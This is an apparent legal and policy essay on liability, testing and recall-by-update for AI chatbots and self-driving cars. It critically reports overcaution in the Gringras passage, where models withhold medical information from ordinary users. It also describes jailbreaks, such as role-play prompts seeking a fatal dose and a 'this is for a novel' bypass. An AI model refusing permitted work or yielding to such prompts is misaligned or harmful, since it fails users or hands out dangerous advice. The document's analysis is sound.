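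Someone injured after the update needs to point to a better alternative design. If checking an interaction database would prevent most of the remaining dangerous answers without adding refusals, the updated model is probably defective too. If no such design exists, the model is probably not defective, even though it still gives dangerous advice 100 times a month. Mondaq reports that plaintiffs in real chatbot cases have proposed "hard refusals" on self-harm as a safer design. A jury should ask how many harmless conversations those refusals would also block.

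The CPSC's rule would apply only if the chatbot were a consumer product. If it were, the agency could well find the model defective as it was before the update, because the danger is not obvious and many of the users are ill. The developer would argue that free conversation, like a knife's sharp edge, makes the model both useful and dangerous. The update weakens that defence by showing that the model can remain useful with much less danger.

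The criteria for a substantial hazard are less clear. The number of defective products could be counted as one model on a server or as every copy in use. But the possible injuries are serious, which can be enough even if their probability isn't high. The rule also has no numerical limit, so the CPSC could reach the same finding at 500 cases and at 100. The refusals would matter if the update were the developer's official remedy, because the CPSC must consider whether a repair "changes the intended functionality of the product" when judging whether a remedy is appropriate.

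An EU court would decide what safety the public is *entitled* to expect, so it could consider the refusals and what was technically possible. Under Article 7(3), the update does not by itself prove that the old version was defective. The improvement also does not prove that the new version is safe. The user's lawyer would cite a recital under which people can legitimately expect a product's algorithms to prevent hazardous behavior. If a court took that to mean no dangerous answers at all, both versions would be defective.

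Gringras argues that excessive caution can itself be a design defect. In his study, six leading models withheld medical information from ordinary users that they gave to people who seemed to be physicians. He says the safer alternative is therefore already running inside the same product. His argument is strongest when a chatbot falsely reassures someone with alarming symptoms. It is weaker when the chatbot simply refuses to answer, because the user may still be worried enough to call a pharmacist.

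### Three million conversations

The developer in the example would struggle to prove its new failure rate before release. If the true rate of dangerous answers is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000,000, testers need enough trials that a model with exactly that rate would have only a 5% chance of producing no dangerous answers. Solving (1 − 0.000001)^*n* = 0.05 gives about 3 million trials. If one dangerous answer appears, testers need about 4.7 million trials in total.

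Good models can also fail the test. A model that gives dangerous advice only once in 10 million conversations would have about a 26% chance of giving such advice at least once in 3 million trials.

The trials must also resemble real use. Asking the same 1,000 questions 3,000 times each reveals little about how the model answers others. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) cites research showing that a model's behavior can change when someone repeats a prompt, rewords it or adds distracting details. Someone must then grade the answers. At two minutes per answer, a pharmacist would need 100,000 hours to grade all 3 million. Software could do most of the grading, but if it missed half of the dangerous answers, the number of trials needed would double.

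Testers can save effort by concentrating on risky questions. If all the dangerous answers came from 1% of conversations, such as those about lithium or blood thinners, a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 within that group would keep the overall rate below 1 in a million. Testers could show this with 30,000 trials in that group without a failure, but they would also need good evidence that the other 99% of conversations were safe.

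After release, the developer has far more data than anyone else. A developer whose system handles 100 million conversations a month reaches 3 million in less than a day, while an injured user has only her own conversation. A court can order the developer to disclose its failure rate, but only if the developer has measured it.

Ramakrishnan warns that liability gives developers a reason not to measure it, because test results can show that a company knew about a danger, which exposes the company to punitive damages. Test results can also help a defendant, as OpenAI hoped when it told the court in *Raine* that GPT-4o had passed its mental-health tests. Ramakrishnan suggests letting a negligence claim reach a jury without further proof of carelessness if a model clearly violates legitimate expectations of safe performance, or behaves much like a person committing a crime or an intentional wrong.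 The user in the example could then rely on her transcript instead of 3 million test runs.

### The comparison with drugs

Defenders of the existing tests can argue that the law has dealt with chance for decades. The oral polio vaccine that Americans used until 2000 paralyzed about one person for every 2.4 million doses, and nobody could predict whom. Under the Restatement, a prescription drug's design is defective only if reasonable doctors who knew its risks and benefits would not prescribe it to any class of patients. According to a recital in the EU's new directive, medicines can cause harm without being defective.

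The EU's Court of Justice applied similar reasoning to pacemakers in 2015, holding that if a group of them has a potential defect, each one can count as defective without proof that the particular device was faulty. Ramakrishnan points out that courts already judge car makers by their fatality rates and their decisions about what to release. He thinks courts don't need to understand the inside of a model, just as they don't need to understand the brain of a careless driver.

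This argument answers the claim that random behavior makes the tests unusable, but it does not justify treating models as leniently as drugs. A drug's molecule stays the same for decades, so evidence about it accumulates, and a doctor usually decides who should take it. Its side effects are often inseparable from its benefits. Developers can keep adjusting their models, so they have less reason to call a particular failure unavoidable.

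### Misuse and jailbreaks

Many users of a medication chatbot will misspell a drug's name, forget to mention another prescription or ask while feverish. The EU's definition of foreseeable use includes misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as a lapse of concentration or the predictable behavior of children. A chatbot that is safe only when users describe their medicines accurately would probably fail that standard.

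The CPSC added misuse and its foreseeability to its defect factors in 2006. In 2017, a majority of its commissioners decided that a design defect could arise from foreseeable misuse of Zen Magnets. These are balls about 5 millimetres wide that can seriously injure someone who swallows more than one. Buerkle (2017), in *Opinion of Acting Chairman Ann Marie Buerkle*, objected that the relevant sentence of the rule mentioned only "operation or use", but she accepted that misuse could matter when the agency judged warnings or weighed a product's risks against its usefulness.

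Some users jailbreak a model, meaning they write prompts to defeat its safeguards. Suppose a man pastes in instructions telling a chatbot to play a pharmacist without rules, then asks for a fatal dose. Developers test for such prompts, so they can foresee them. If he harms himself, an EU court can still reduce or refuse compensation because he was at fault, having worked to get an answer he knew was dangerous. If he poisons somebody else and the model was defective, his act does not reduce what the developer owes the victim.

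Whether the model was defective should depend partly on how hard the safeguard was to defeat. If a user can get past it by saying "this is for a novel," curious teenagers will soon discover that. If an expert needs weeks to defeat it, a court could reasonably find the protection adequate, just as a good lock is not defective because a skilled burglar can open it.

Jurors may put too much blame on users. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, gave 199 mock jurors invented accidents involving generative AI, and 36% of them assigned some fault to the AI system itself. The researchers then told the jurors that the system could not legally be at fault. In 27% to 73% of the responses that had blamed the AI, depending on the measure, jurors shifted some of that blame to the victim or the user. The accidents involved several parties who might share the fault,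 so the shift could be smaller if the victim had done nothing wrong.

### Compared with what?

The old model's record sounds terrible when stated as 500 dangerous answers a month, but excellent when stated as a failure rate of 1 in 200,000. A careful human is one possible benchmark. If pharmacists gave dangerous advice once in 20,000 similar conversations, the model would be ten times safer. This comparison is fair for a product sold as a substitute for a pharmacist, provided the pharmacist can ask follow-up questions as usual.

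But an average can hide a danger to a small group. Suppose people taking lithium have 100,000 of the 100 million conversations and receive all 500 dangerous answers. They then get a dangerous answer in 1 of every 200 conversations. A court should not excuse that rate just because the model gives everyone else excellent advice.

A rival model can be evidence that a safer design is feasible, but it may be safer only because it refuses more questions. Under the directive, a product is not defective merely because a better one is on the market. Two English cases under the EU's older liability rules show how much the benchmark matters. In 2001 a judge found blood infected with hepatitis C defective because the public was entitled to expect clean blood, even though doctors knew some infection was unavoidable. In 2018 another judge compared an artificial hip's failure rate with that of other hips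 and rejected the patients' claims.

The previous version is most useful as a benchmark when an update makes a model worse. The developer can hardly call the old version an unrealistic alternative, because it was running that version until the update. When an update makes a model better, courts should be slower to find the old version defective, because otherwise developers would have a reason to delay improvements.

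*When the Tool Breaks* (Austin Litle, Morris and Das, 2026) proposes a stricter comparison for legal research software, under which a company's choice of a generative model is itself a design defect if a feasible alternative would never invent cases. For medicines, the equivalent alternative is a database of known interactions. The argument is persuasive for a tool that only checks whether two drugs are safe together, but less so for a general chatbot, because a database cannot interpret a parent's description of a rash.

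For most claims, the fairest benchmark is the safest version of the model the developer could reasonably have offered at the time without making it much less useful. Human performance can serve as a minimum standard where the company invites people to rely on the model instead of a professional.

### Can an evaluation be a safety standard?

Developers already run evaluations, which are sets of test questions with rules for grading the answers. A regulator could turn one into a safety standard by setting a passing score. The CPSC's rule allows the agency to consider whether a product meets a voluntary standard, but a company that meets even a mandatory standard must still report a dangerous defect. EU courts also take relevant safety requirements into account. A passing score would therefore help a developer's case but would not guarantee a win.

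The American test for child-resistant medicine packaging is a useful precedent. At least 80% of the young children tested must fail to open the package, even after an adult shows them how, and at least 90% of the older adults in a separate test must be able to open it. A standard for medication advice could likewise limit both dangerous answers and wrongful refusals, so a developer could not pass by making its model refuse everything.

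Child-resistant packaging is much easier to test, because a few hundred people are enough when the standard allows one child in five to open the package. A limit of one dangerous answer in a million would need a different approach. Before release, testers could concentrate on the most dangerous drug combinations and fail any model that approved a well-known lethal one. After release, the developer could measure the overall rate of dangerous answers in real conversations and report it to the regulator.

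Someone other than the developer should choose the test questions and keep them secret, because a developer could otherwise train its model on them without making it safer on other questions. The result would apply only to the version tested, with its filters and instructions. A developer that changed its model every month would have to repeat the test each time or show that the change could not affect medication advice.

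## What recalls by software update have and have not repaired

A company that finds a defect in its software can often send a correction to every customer within days, so recalls may be the part of product-safety law that suits software best. Makers of household products have repaired goods this way since at least 2014, and car makers and robotaxi operators now do it routinely. These companies can usually show that the new software reached the product, but it is harder to show that the danger has gone, and in some recent cases the danger came back.

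### Four household recalls

The CPSC has overseen recalls of smoke alarms, washing machines, electric skateboards and home batteries in which a remote software change was all or part of the remedy.

| Product | Fault | Units | Reported harm | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nest Protect alarm (2014) | Movement nearby could delay the alarm in a fire | About 440,000 | None | An update switched off one feature |
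| Samsung top-load washers (2022) | Short circuits and overheating | About 663,500 | 51 reports of smoke, melting, overheating or fire; three people inhaled smoke | An update by internet or dongle |
| Onewheel skateboards (2023) | The board stops balancing the rider beyond its limits | 300,000 | Dozens of reports, including four deaths | A new warning on four models; store credit for the two oldest |
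| Tesla Powerwall 2 (2025) | Battery cells can fail and overheat | About 10,500 | 22 reports of overheating, including five fires; no injuries | Remote discharge, then replacement |

In the Nest case, software caused the danger. The alarm's Nest Wave feature let people silence some alerts by waving an arm. According to CPSC's *Nest Labs Recalls to Repair Nest Protect Smoke CO Alarms* (2014), activity near the alarm during a real fire could delay the alert. Nest disabled the feature with an update, but owners who had never connected their alarms to the internet had to connect them to receive it.

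Samsung used software to deal with a hardware problem, overheating in the washer's control panel. The CPSC told owners to stop using their machines until they had the update. Washers already connected to Wi-Fi downloaded it automatically. Samsung mailed a free plug-in dongle to people whose washers had no Wi-Fi or who did not want to connect them. Everyone else had to follow Samsung's *Important Software Update Instructions for Recall of Certain Top-Load Washers*. They needed a Samsung account, a phone app and a 2.4 GHz network whose name contained only letters and numbers. A phone's hotspot would not work. They then had to leave the washer off for 30 minutes, switch it on and off again, and wait about an hour. Samsung also promised a free physical repair if the control panel still needed one after the update.

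Software did much less to fix the Onewheel, a skateboard with one fat wheel and a motor that keeps it level. When the motor reaches its limit, the board stops balancing and the rider falls. The CPSC warned the public about the board in November 2022. The manufacturer, Future Motion, refused to recall it and rejected "unjustified and alarmist claims", according to MPR News' *All Onewheel e-skateboards are recalled after reported deaths* (2023). It agreed to a recall ten months later. The remedy in CPSC's *Future Motion Recalls Onewheel Self-Balancing Electric Skateboards Due to Crash Hazard* (2023) is a firmware update that makes the board buzz when it nears its limits. The update doesn't change those limits, so it protects only riders who notice the buzz and slow down. The two oldest models could not get the update, but their owners could claim a partial refund, as store credit, after proving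 that they had disposed of the board.

Tesla used software to make fires much less likely in defective Powerwall 2 home batteries, but it still has to replace them. Some units had cells that could overheat. CPSC's *Tesla Recalls Powerwall 2 AC Battery Power Systems* (2025) reports that Tesla remotely drained the affected batteries that were online. They will stay empty until Tesla replaces them, so owners who paid about $8,000 for backup power have none in the meantime.

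Of the household recalls, only Nest's involved a fault that began in software, and Nest removed the feature instead of fixing how the alarm recognized a hand wave. These recalls therefore give little evidence that an update can correct a faulty behavior while keeping the function people bought the product for.

### Reaching the product

Ordinary recalls miss most of the products in people's homes. CPSC staff told a workshop in 2017 that companies had corrected about 65% of the units they recalled, but that most of the corrected units were still in warehouses and shops. Companies had corrected about 6% of the recalled products that consumers already owned. That low rate makes the remaining danger look greater than it is, because people throw away many cheap goods without telling the maker. The rate is higher for cars. The US Government Accountability Office found in 2011 that owners had brought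 in about 65% of recalled vehicles for repair within 18 months.

An update can do far better than either. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, installed a fix on all 3,067 affected cars in 12 days in November 2025. But Waymo owns all its cars, so the repair didn't depend on customers answering a letter or connecting to Wi-Fi. None of the four CPSC notices gives the share of owners who installed the new software, so nobody can compare those recalls with the 6%.

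Suppose the maker of the connected heater from earlier sections issues a repair by update, and the 80% of heaters that are online install it automatically. If the owners of the other 20% respond as consumers usually do, the maker will repair 6% of those, or 1.2% of the total. The recall would then repair about 81% of all the heaters, far more than household recalls usually do. Almost all the remaining danger would be in homes whose owners had never connected the heater and whom the maker might have no way to contact. However, if the fault itself arrived by update, those heaters would never have had it.

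A completion rate also counts only installations, so it can reach 100 percent even if the update doesn't remove the danger.

### Tesla's Autopilot

Tesla's Autopilot steers a car and controls its speed, but a human driver has to supervise it constantly. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigated whether Tesla did enough to keep those drivers attentive, and identified at least 13 fatal crashes. NHTSA began presenting its concerns to Tesla in October 2023, according to its *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), and Tesla filed a recall of more than 2 million cars on 12 December. Tesla described the defect as controls that "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse".

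The defect lay in how drivers behaved while using Tesla's Autopilot. Autopilot could steer exactly as Tesla intended while the driver looked at a phone. Tesla's update included stronger warnings and a rule that suspends Autopilot for drivers who repeatedly ignore them.

NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024 and on the same day opened a recall query, which is an investigation into whether the fix worked. Tesla had reported 20 crashes involving cars with the new software, according to Transport Topics' *NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix*. To judge the fix from that number, the agency would need to know how many such crashes to expect, since 2 million cars will have some crashes however good the software is.

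NHTSA's own tests are stronger evidence. Its staff covered the camera that watches the driver, compared cars with and without the update, and were "unable to identify a difference" in when the warnings began, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024).

Parts of the remedy were also optional. Tesla had added a setting that lets the driver start Autopilot with one pull of a stalk instead of two, to reduce confusion about whether it is on. IoT World Today reported NHTSA's concern that this setting was not the default on cars already on the road and that drivers could easily turn it off. Drivers also had to activate a new function that slows the car more noticeably when Autopilot disengages, to alert them to take over. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who studies automated-vehicle safety, told Fortune (2024) that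 NHTSA was in effect asking Tesla how a function could count as a remedy if the update left it switched off.

After the recall, Tesla released some further software updates that also concerned safety, including one meant to reduce crashes on wet roads, but did not include them in the recall. NHTSA asked about their effects. If crashes fall after several overlapping updates, an investigator will struggle to tell whether the recall remedy contributed.

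### Cruise and the car that pulled over

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car braked hard but hit her. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over towards the curb, dragging her about 20 feet.

The car did not detect the person underneath it, so it pulled over, which is right after most minor collisions but was dangerous in this one. Cruise recalled 950 cars that November and changed the software so that a car would stay still after a crash like this. Cruise estimated that, without the change, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once in every 10 million to 100 million miles.

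Nobody learned from public roads whether the repair worked. California had suspended Cruise's driverless permits two weeks before the recall, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Even if the cars had gone back into service, a fault that rare would have taken a long time to reappear. Engineers can recreate the San Francisco crash in a simulator and confirm that the car now stays still, but it is harder to confirm that it will stay still in every similar crash.

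### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo's recall over school buses is the best documented test of whether an update can repair learned driving behavior. In most American states, drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and wait until the children are safely across.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) attributes the fault to a software release dated 20 August 2025. The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles, and the release changed how they predicted what other road users intended to do. After the change, the software sometimes treated a car waiting at a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car drove on to clear the road. Neither the feature, which had caused no such problem before, nor the new prediction method was dangerous alone.

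Most of Waymo's fleet had the software release by mid-September. On 22 September, a Waymo in Atlanta stopped at a school bus, then drove around the front of it and down its far side, close to children who were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after seeing a media report. Because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, NHTSA inferred in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) that similar incidents had probably happened before.

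Waymo's engineers found the cause that month. The company decided on 30 October to send out a special update and installed it between 5 and 17 November. It linked the fault to 12 traffic citations, all between 25 September and 14 November, and to no collisions. Its safety board did not decide to call the change a recall until 2 December, after looking at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally.

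The school district in Austin, Texas, whose buses carry cameras, had documented 19 violations by late November, according to *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from NHTSA official Topka (2025). By late January it had documented 23, and its spokesperson told Education Week (2026) that violations had continued after the recall. The district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road when children were going to and from school.

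The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot order recalls, reconstructs one of the later cases in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the morning of 12 January, an empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children. It then sent a remote human assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

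The car stopped as it should have, but its software could not confidently identify what the sensors had detected, and a person gave it the wrong answer. Waymo had described a different fault to NHTSA, in which the software determined that the car was blocking the bus. The November update may have completely removed the cause that Waymo identified, but a car in Austin still passed a loading school bus, which is the outcome that matters to parents and under the law.

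On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo cars, nearly three-quarters of the company's fleet. The agency said most of the school-bus violations it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). It will examine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026).

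NHTSA says most of the Waymo school bus incidents it counted came after the software fix, but the incident rate may still have fallen. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine school weeks, and roughly 35 school weeks have passed since. If the agency's count covers all of that time and incidents had continued at the same weekly rate, about 80% of them would have come after the fix. If only a bare majority did, the weekly rate fell by nearly three-quarters, and the rate per mile fell further because Waymo's fleet has grown. If 90% did, the weekly rate rose. The public cannot tell which happened because the agency withheld the total from its filing, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out.

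Waymo's evidence is incomplete too, because a citation requires a camera or a witness and then a police officer who decides to write one. Schools were also closed for much of the summer. Still, more than seven months without a citation is a good sign, and is consistent with the company having fixed several causes one after another.

### Closed lanes and flooded roads

Waymo's cars have also driven into roadworks on freeways. In April 2026, six of them passed ramp-closure signs in Phoenix and entered construction zones. On 18 May, seven drove between the cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo took its cars off freeways and decided on 8 June to recall them. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives the cause as failing to recognize the construction zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

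As a remedy, Waymo updated the software to recognize construction zones better, give them more weight and slow the car when it detected a possible one. Waymo also improved its information about planned closures and let remote staff do more to help a car that had entered one. Freeway rides resumed on 25 June, and all 3,871 cars had the new software by 29 June.

Waymo recorded eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November, according to Rivers's (2026) *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. The next day a Waymo used the shoulder to try to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November, citing "recurring incursions" into active construction zones despite the corrections made after May, according to KQED's *‘Hazard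 to Public Safety’*. In a response quoted in Paoletto's (2026) *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, Waymo stressed that the incidents near the construction site had involved no injuries or collisions.

Waymo then stopped freeway driving nationwide and filed another recall on 20 November, for 4,488 cars. That recall has no final repair, and the interim remedy is to keep the cars off freeways. A separate recall filed the same day covers cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand, according to Hogan in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. Waymo had already updated the software for that recall.

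These incidents tend to come in clusters. Five cars entered construction zones on one day in April, seven on one day in May and three on one day in November. When one human driver misreads a row of cones, the next may well read it correctly, but every Waymo with the same software is likely to make the same mistake there. In Phoenix in December 2023, two Waymos hit the same badly towed pickup truck within minutes of each other, which led to the company's first recall. Waymo estimates that 100% of its recalled vehicles have the defect, whereas manufacturers recalling physical parts often estimate only a few percent.

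Waymo has struggled to keep its cars out of floodwater. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo detected deep water on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and drove in. That day, the company began restricting where and when its cars could drive, and it also recalled 3,791 of them. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the restrictions as an interim remedy while the company develops a final one. About two weeks after the recall, Waymo suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and because its cars had again driven into flooded areas, according to SFist (2026).

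The freeway restriction is much easier to enforce than the flood restriction. Freeways have fixed, mapped locations, so Waymo can reliably keep its cars off them, but the flood restriction works only if somebody predicts where and when roads will flood.

### Should an update count as a recall?

In February 2023, after Tesla recalled about 363,000 cars over its Full Self-Driving software, its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that calling an over-the-air update a "recall" was "anachronistic and just flat wrong". His complaint is understandable, because most drivers think a recall means taking the car to a dealer, whereas many Tesla owners receive the repair overnight and learn of the recall from the news.

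The word "recall" also covers very different dangers. In early 2024 Tesla recalled about 2.2 million cars because some warning lights on the screen used letters that were too small. That recall was as large as the one for Autopilot but much less important. Owners who see many such notices may start to ignore them, including one telling them to stop using a washing machine that could catch fire. Bad publicity might also discourage a company from admitting that an update concerns safety.

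Under American law, a manufacturer that decides its vehicle has a safety defect must notify NHTSA and the owners and provide a free remedy, which need not involve taking the car to a dealer. In October 2021, NHTSA asked Tesla why it had not filed a recall when, after a series of crashes into parked emergency vehicles, it updated Autopilot to recognize their flashing lights. The agency's position was that an update that fixes a safety defect requires a recall, however the company delivers it.

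The word "recall" matters less than the duties that come with it, such as public notice. On 24 November 2025, a week after Waymo finished installing its school-bus fix, Topka emailed the company to ask whether it had made one. Without the recall, people outside Waymo might never have learned that an August update caused the problem. In 2019, CPSC staff worried about this kind of unannounced repair in household products.

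Recall notices do not necessarily reach the people in danger. Vehicle law requires letters to owners, and Waymo owns its cars, so it told NHTSA that it did not need to notify anybody else. Children crossing in front of school buses, their parents and the bus drivers have no right to a letter. For robotaxis, requiring notice to the cities and school districts where the cars operate would make more sense.

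Once a manufacturer decides that a safety defect exists, it also has five working days to report it. Waymo decided on the flood recall on Friday 24 April and reported it on Friday 1 May, according to NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026). The deadline is weaker than it looks, because it starts with the company's decision. In the school-bus case, Waymo reached that decision more than a month after choosing to send out the fix. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) describes an earlier recall of 1,212 cars whose software the company had replaced six months before it filed. NHTSA can fine companies that put off the decision, as it did when it fined General Motors $35 million over its ignition switches.

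The filing creates a record that other people can use. Waymo had to give the date of the faulty release, the number of cars, the cause, the known incidents and the contents of the fix. California officials or a lawyer for an injured child could compare the November incidents with the corrections Waymo had made since May. But the record is reliable only if the company is honest. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA omitted that its car had dragged the pedestrian, and the company later paid a $1.5 million penalty.

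Finally, labeling an update a recall allows NHTSA to check the repair. The agency could open its recall queries on Autopilot and on school buses because each involved an official remedy whose results it could examine. If it finds a remedy inadequate, it can order the manufacturer to do more. With an ordinary update, the manufacturer makes no promise to the government about what the update will achieve, so NHTSA has nothing comparable to check.

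Congress could meet Musk's objection by calling these events "safety updates" and reserving "recall" for products that people have to stop using or send back. That would be reasonable only if all the duties of a recall stayed in place. If companies could escape those duties by delivering a repair over the internet, the repairs that are easiest to make quietly would get the least scrutiny.

### Why some faults return

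Updates have worked best where the company could remove the feature that caused the problem. Nest turned off the feature that let people silence its smoke alarm by waving, so it did not have to work out how to distinguish a deliberate wave from panicked movement. In 2022 Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars that it had programmed to roll slowly through some stop signs. It was able to switch the behavior off with an update because a person had written the rule that produced it.

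Waymo's cars passed school buses at first because a prediction method interacted with a feature meant to make them considerate, and later because a car's uncertainty combined with a human's wrong answer. No one at Waymo wrote a rule telling the cars to do this, so to stop it without taking them off the road, Waymo has to find and correct every cause. Closed lanes present the same problem because the arrangement of cones and signs differs from site to site, and a car that handles one site may fail at a later one.

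A regulator can quickly find out whether an update has fixed a common fault. Waymo received 12 citations over 50 days, or about 1.7 a week. If an update had changed nothing, the chance of two school weeks passing without another citation would be only about 3%, assuming the citations were independent. By early December 2025, before Waymo filed its recall, the company and NHTSA could have had good evidence of whether the violations were continuing.

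Repairs of rare faults take much longer to verify. If a crash happens once in 10 million miles, a fleet must drive about 30 million miles without a repeat to show with 95% confidence that the rate has fallen at all. At two million miles a week, that takes 15 weeks. If the crash happens once in 100 million miles, the other end of Cruise's estimate, it takes nearly three years, and the company will have changed the software many times by then.

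Two changes would make software recalls more useful for faults of this kind. The recall report could define the defect by what the car does, such as passing a stopped school bus, so that a company could not treat the matter as finished after correcting one cause. The company could also be required to publish the number of incidents per million miles before and after the update, including those that brought no citation. Waymo found its first school-bus case through its own monitoring, without a police report, so it could probably produce those numbers now.

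## Who answers for software that changes after sale?

Waymo's cars began passing school buses after a software release. Waymo had written the release and owned the cars. Responsibility is harder to assign when one company sells a product and another changes the software the product depends on.

EU safety law ties most of a manufacturer's duties, including its first risk assessment, to the moment it places a product on the market. If the software changes every month, that assessment may soon describe a version that is no longer in use. EU lawmakers have responded by treating some changes as creating a new product, and by extending liability and security duties beyond the sale.

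### Changing someone else's product

Article 13 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/988* (2023), the GPSR, deals with companies that alter products they did not make. A company that substantially modifies another company's product takes on the manufacturer's duties. It makes no difference whether the company uses a screwdriver or code. The change must affect the product's safety and also meet three conditions:

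- The original risk assessment did not foresee it.
- It creates a new hazard, changes the nature of an existing one or increases the risk.
- Consumers did not make it themselves, or have someone make it, for their own use.

Suppose a pharmacy chain licenses a recipe chatbot from a developer and retrains it to also answer questions about medicines. If the GPSR covers chatbots, the chain becomes a manufacturer, but a customer who rewrites the original chatbot's instructions at home to make it discuss medicines does not.

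It is less clear how much of the chatbot the chain must answer for. Under Article 13, it answers for only the part it changed, or for the whole product if the change affects the product's safety. But only a change that affects safety counts as substantial, so read literally, the article always makes the chain answer for the whole product. The European Commission avoids this result in its guidelines by limiting the duties to the modified part if the change "does not affect the product as a whole". The company that made the change has to show this. That would be difficult for the pharmacy chain, because one model produces both the recipes and the medical answers, and retraining it for one task can alter how it performs the other.

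Article 13 applies only to someone "other than the manufacturer", so it adds nothing when the heater's maker sends out its own faulty update, because the maker already has a manufacturer's duties. The article also does not apply to products under EU harmonisation legislation, such as the laws on toys and radio equipment, which excludes nearly every toy and Wi-Fi device. The main software left is standalone apps and chatbots, and whether the GPSR covers them is still disputed.

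### When an update makes a new product

For toys and other goods with a CE mark, companies and authorities turn to the European Commission's *The 'Blue Guide' on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (2022). The guide is not legally binding, but the accountants' body ICAEW (2022) calls it key to interpreting EU product rules. Under its test, a software change substantially modifies a product if all three of these statements are true:

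1. The update changes the product's original functions, type or performance, and the initial risk assessment did not foresee this.
2. The nature of the hazard has changed, or the level of risk has increased.
3. A business makes the changed product available, or puts it into service where the relevant law covers that step.

The law firm CMS explains that most updates fail this test and count as maintenance. For example, a manufacturer that corrects a spelling mistake on a washing machine's display does not have to certify the machine again.

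The last condition fits over-the-air updates badly. When the heater's maker sends out new software, the heaters are already in people's homes, and nobody supplies them again. One could argue that the test never applies to the updated heaters, however dangerous the update is. The European Union closed this gap for liability purposes in a recital to the New Product Liability Directive, which treats a substantially modified product as made available when it is modified, whether the cause is an update or an AI system's continuous learning.

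Oddly, the condition about foresight also lets a manufacturer avoid having to treat changed software as a new product if its risk assessment predicted the change. That is reasonable if the assessment describes which changes will happen, what limits apply and how the company will test them. "The model may change from time to time" should not be enough, but the legal test does not specify how precise the prediction must be.

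### Liability for updates, and for missing ones

A manufacturer can normally defeat a product liability claim by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product reached the market. Article 11 of the European Union's New Product Liability Directive keeps this defence for a bicycle that someone damages later, but removes it for most software. A manufacturer cannot use the defence if the defect comes from software, an update, a connected digital service, a substantial modification or the lack of an update needed for safety, and that cause is within the manufacturer's control.

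Control covers what the manufacturer does itself, what it lets another company do, and any period in which it can send updates. A recital gives the example of a manufacturer that presents a smart television as including a video app, though the owner has to download the app from another company's website. If the app later becomes defective, the makers of the television and the app are both liable.

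The rule on missing updates could matter for medical advice. Suppose researchers discover in 2029 that two common medicines are dangerous together, but Katrin's health app continues to approve the combination because its maker has stopped updating it. Nobody could have called that answer defective in 2027, but the company could still be liable because it was able to send a correction and did not. The company would point out that the recital on missing updates is mainly about cybersecurity. But the article refers to updates "necessary to maintain safety", which is broad enough to cover a medical correction. The development risk defence would probably not help the company, since it also takes account of what scientists learned while the product was in the manufacturer's control.

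The directive does not require anyone to supply updates, but it makes manufacturers liable for some of the harm that results if they don't. They are not liable if they supplied an update and the owner failed to install it. A company might also try to avoid liability by dismantling its update servers and arguing that it could no longer send updates. A court should be reluctant to accept this argument while people still use the product, but the text leaves room for it.

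Small changes can also add up without restarting the ten-year limit on claims, because only a substantial modification does that. An app could reach the limit after a hundred minor updates, with hardly any of its original code left.

American law is less settled, because under the Restatement's test a product is judged as it was at the time of sale or distribution. Someone burned by the heater after the faulty update could argue that the update was itself a defective product, distributed on the day it arrived. If the court refused to treat an update as a product, the victim could still sue the maker for carelessness in writing or testing it.

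### Five years of security support

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act goes further than the liability rules by requiring manufacturers to fix security flaws after sale. It applies to hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. Manufacturers must handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). Where technically feasible, they must supply security updates separately from new features, so owners can accept a repair without accepting new behavior.

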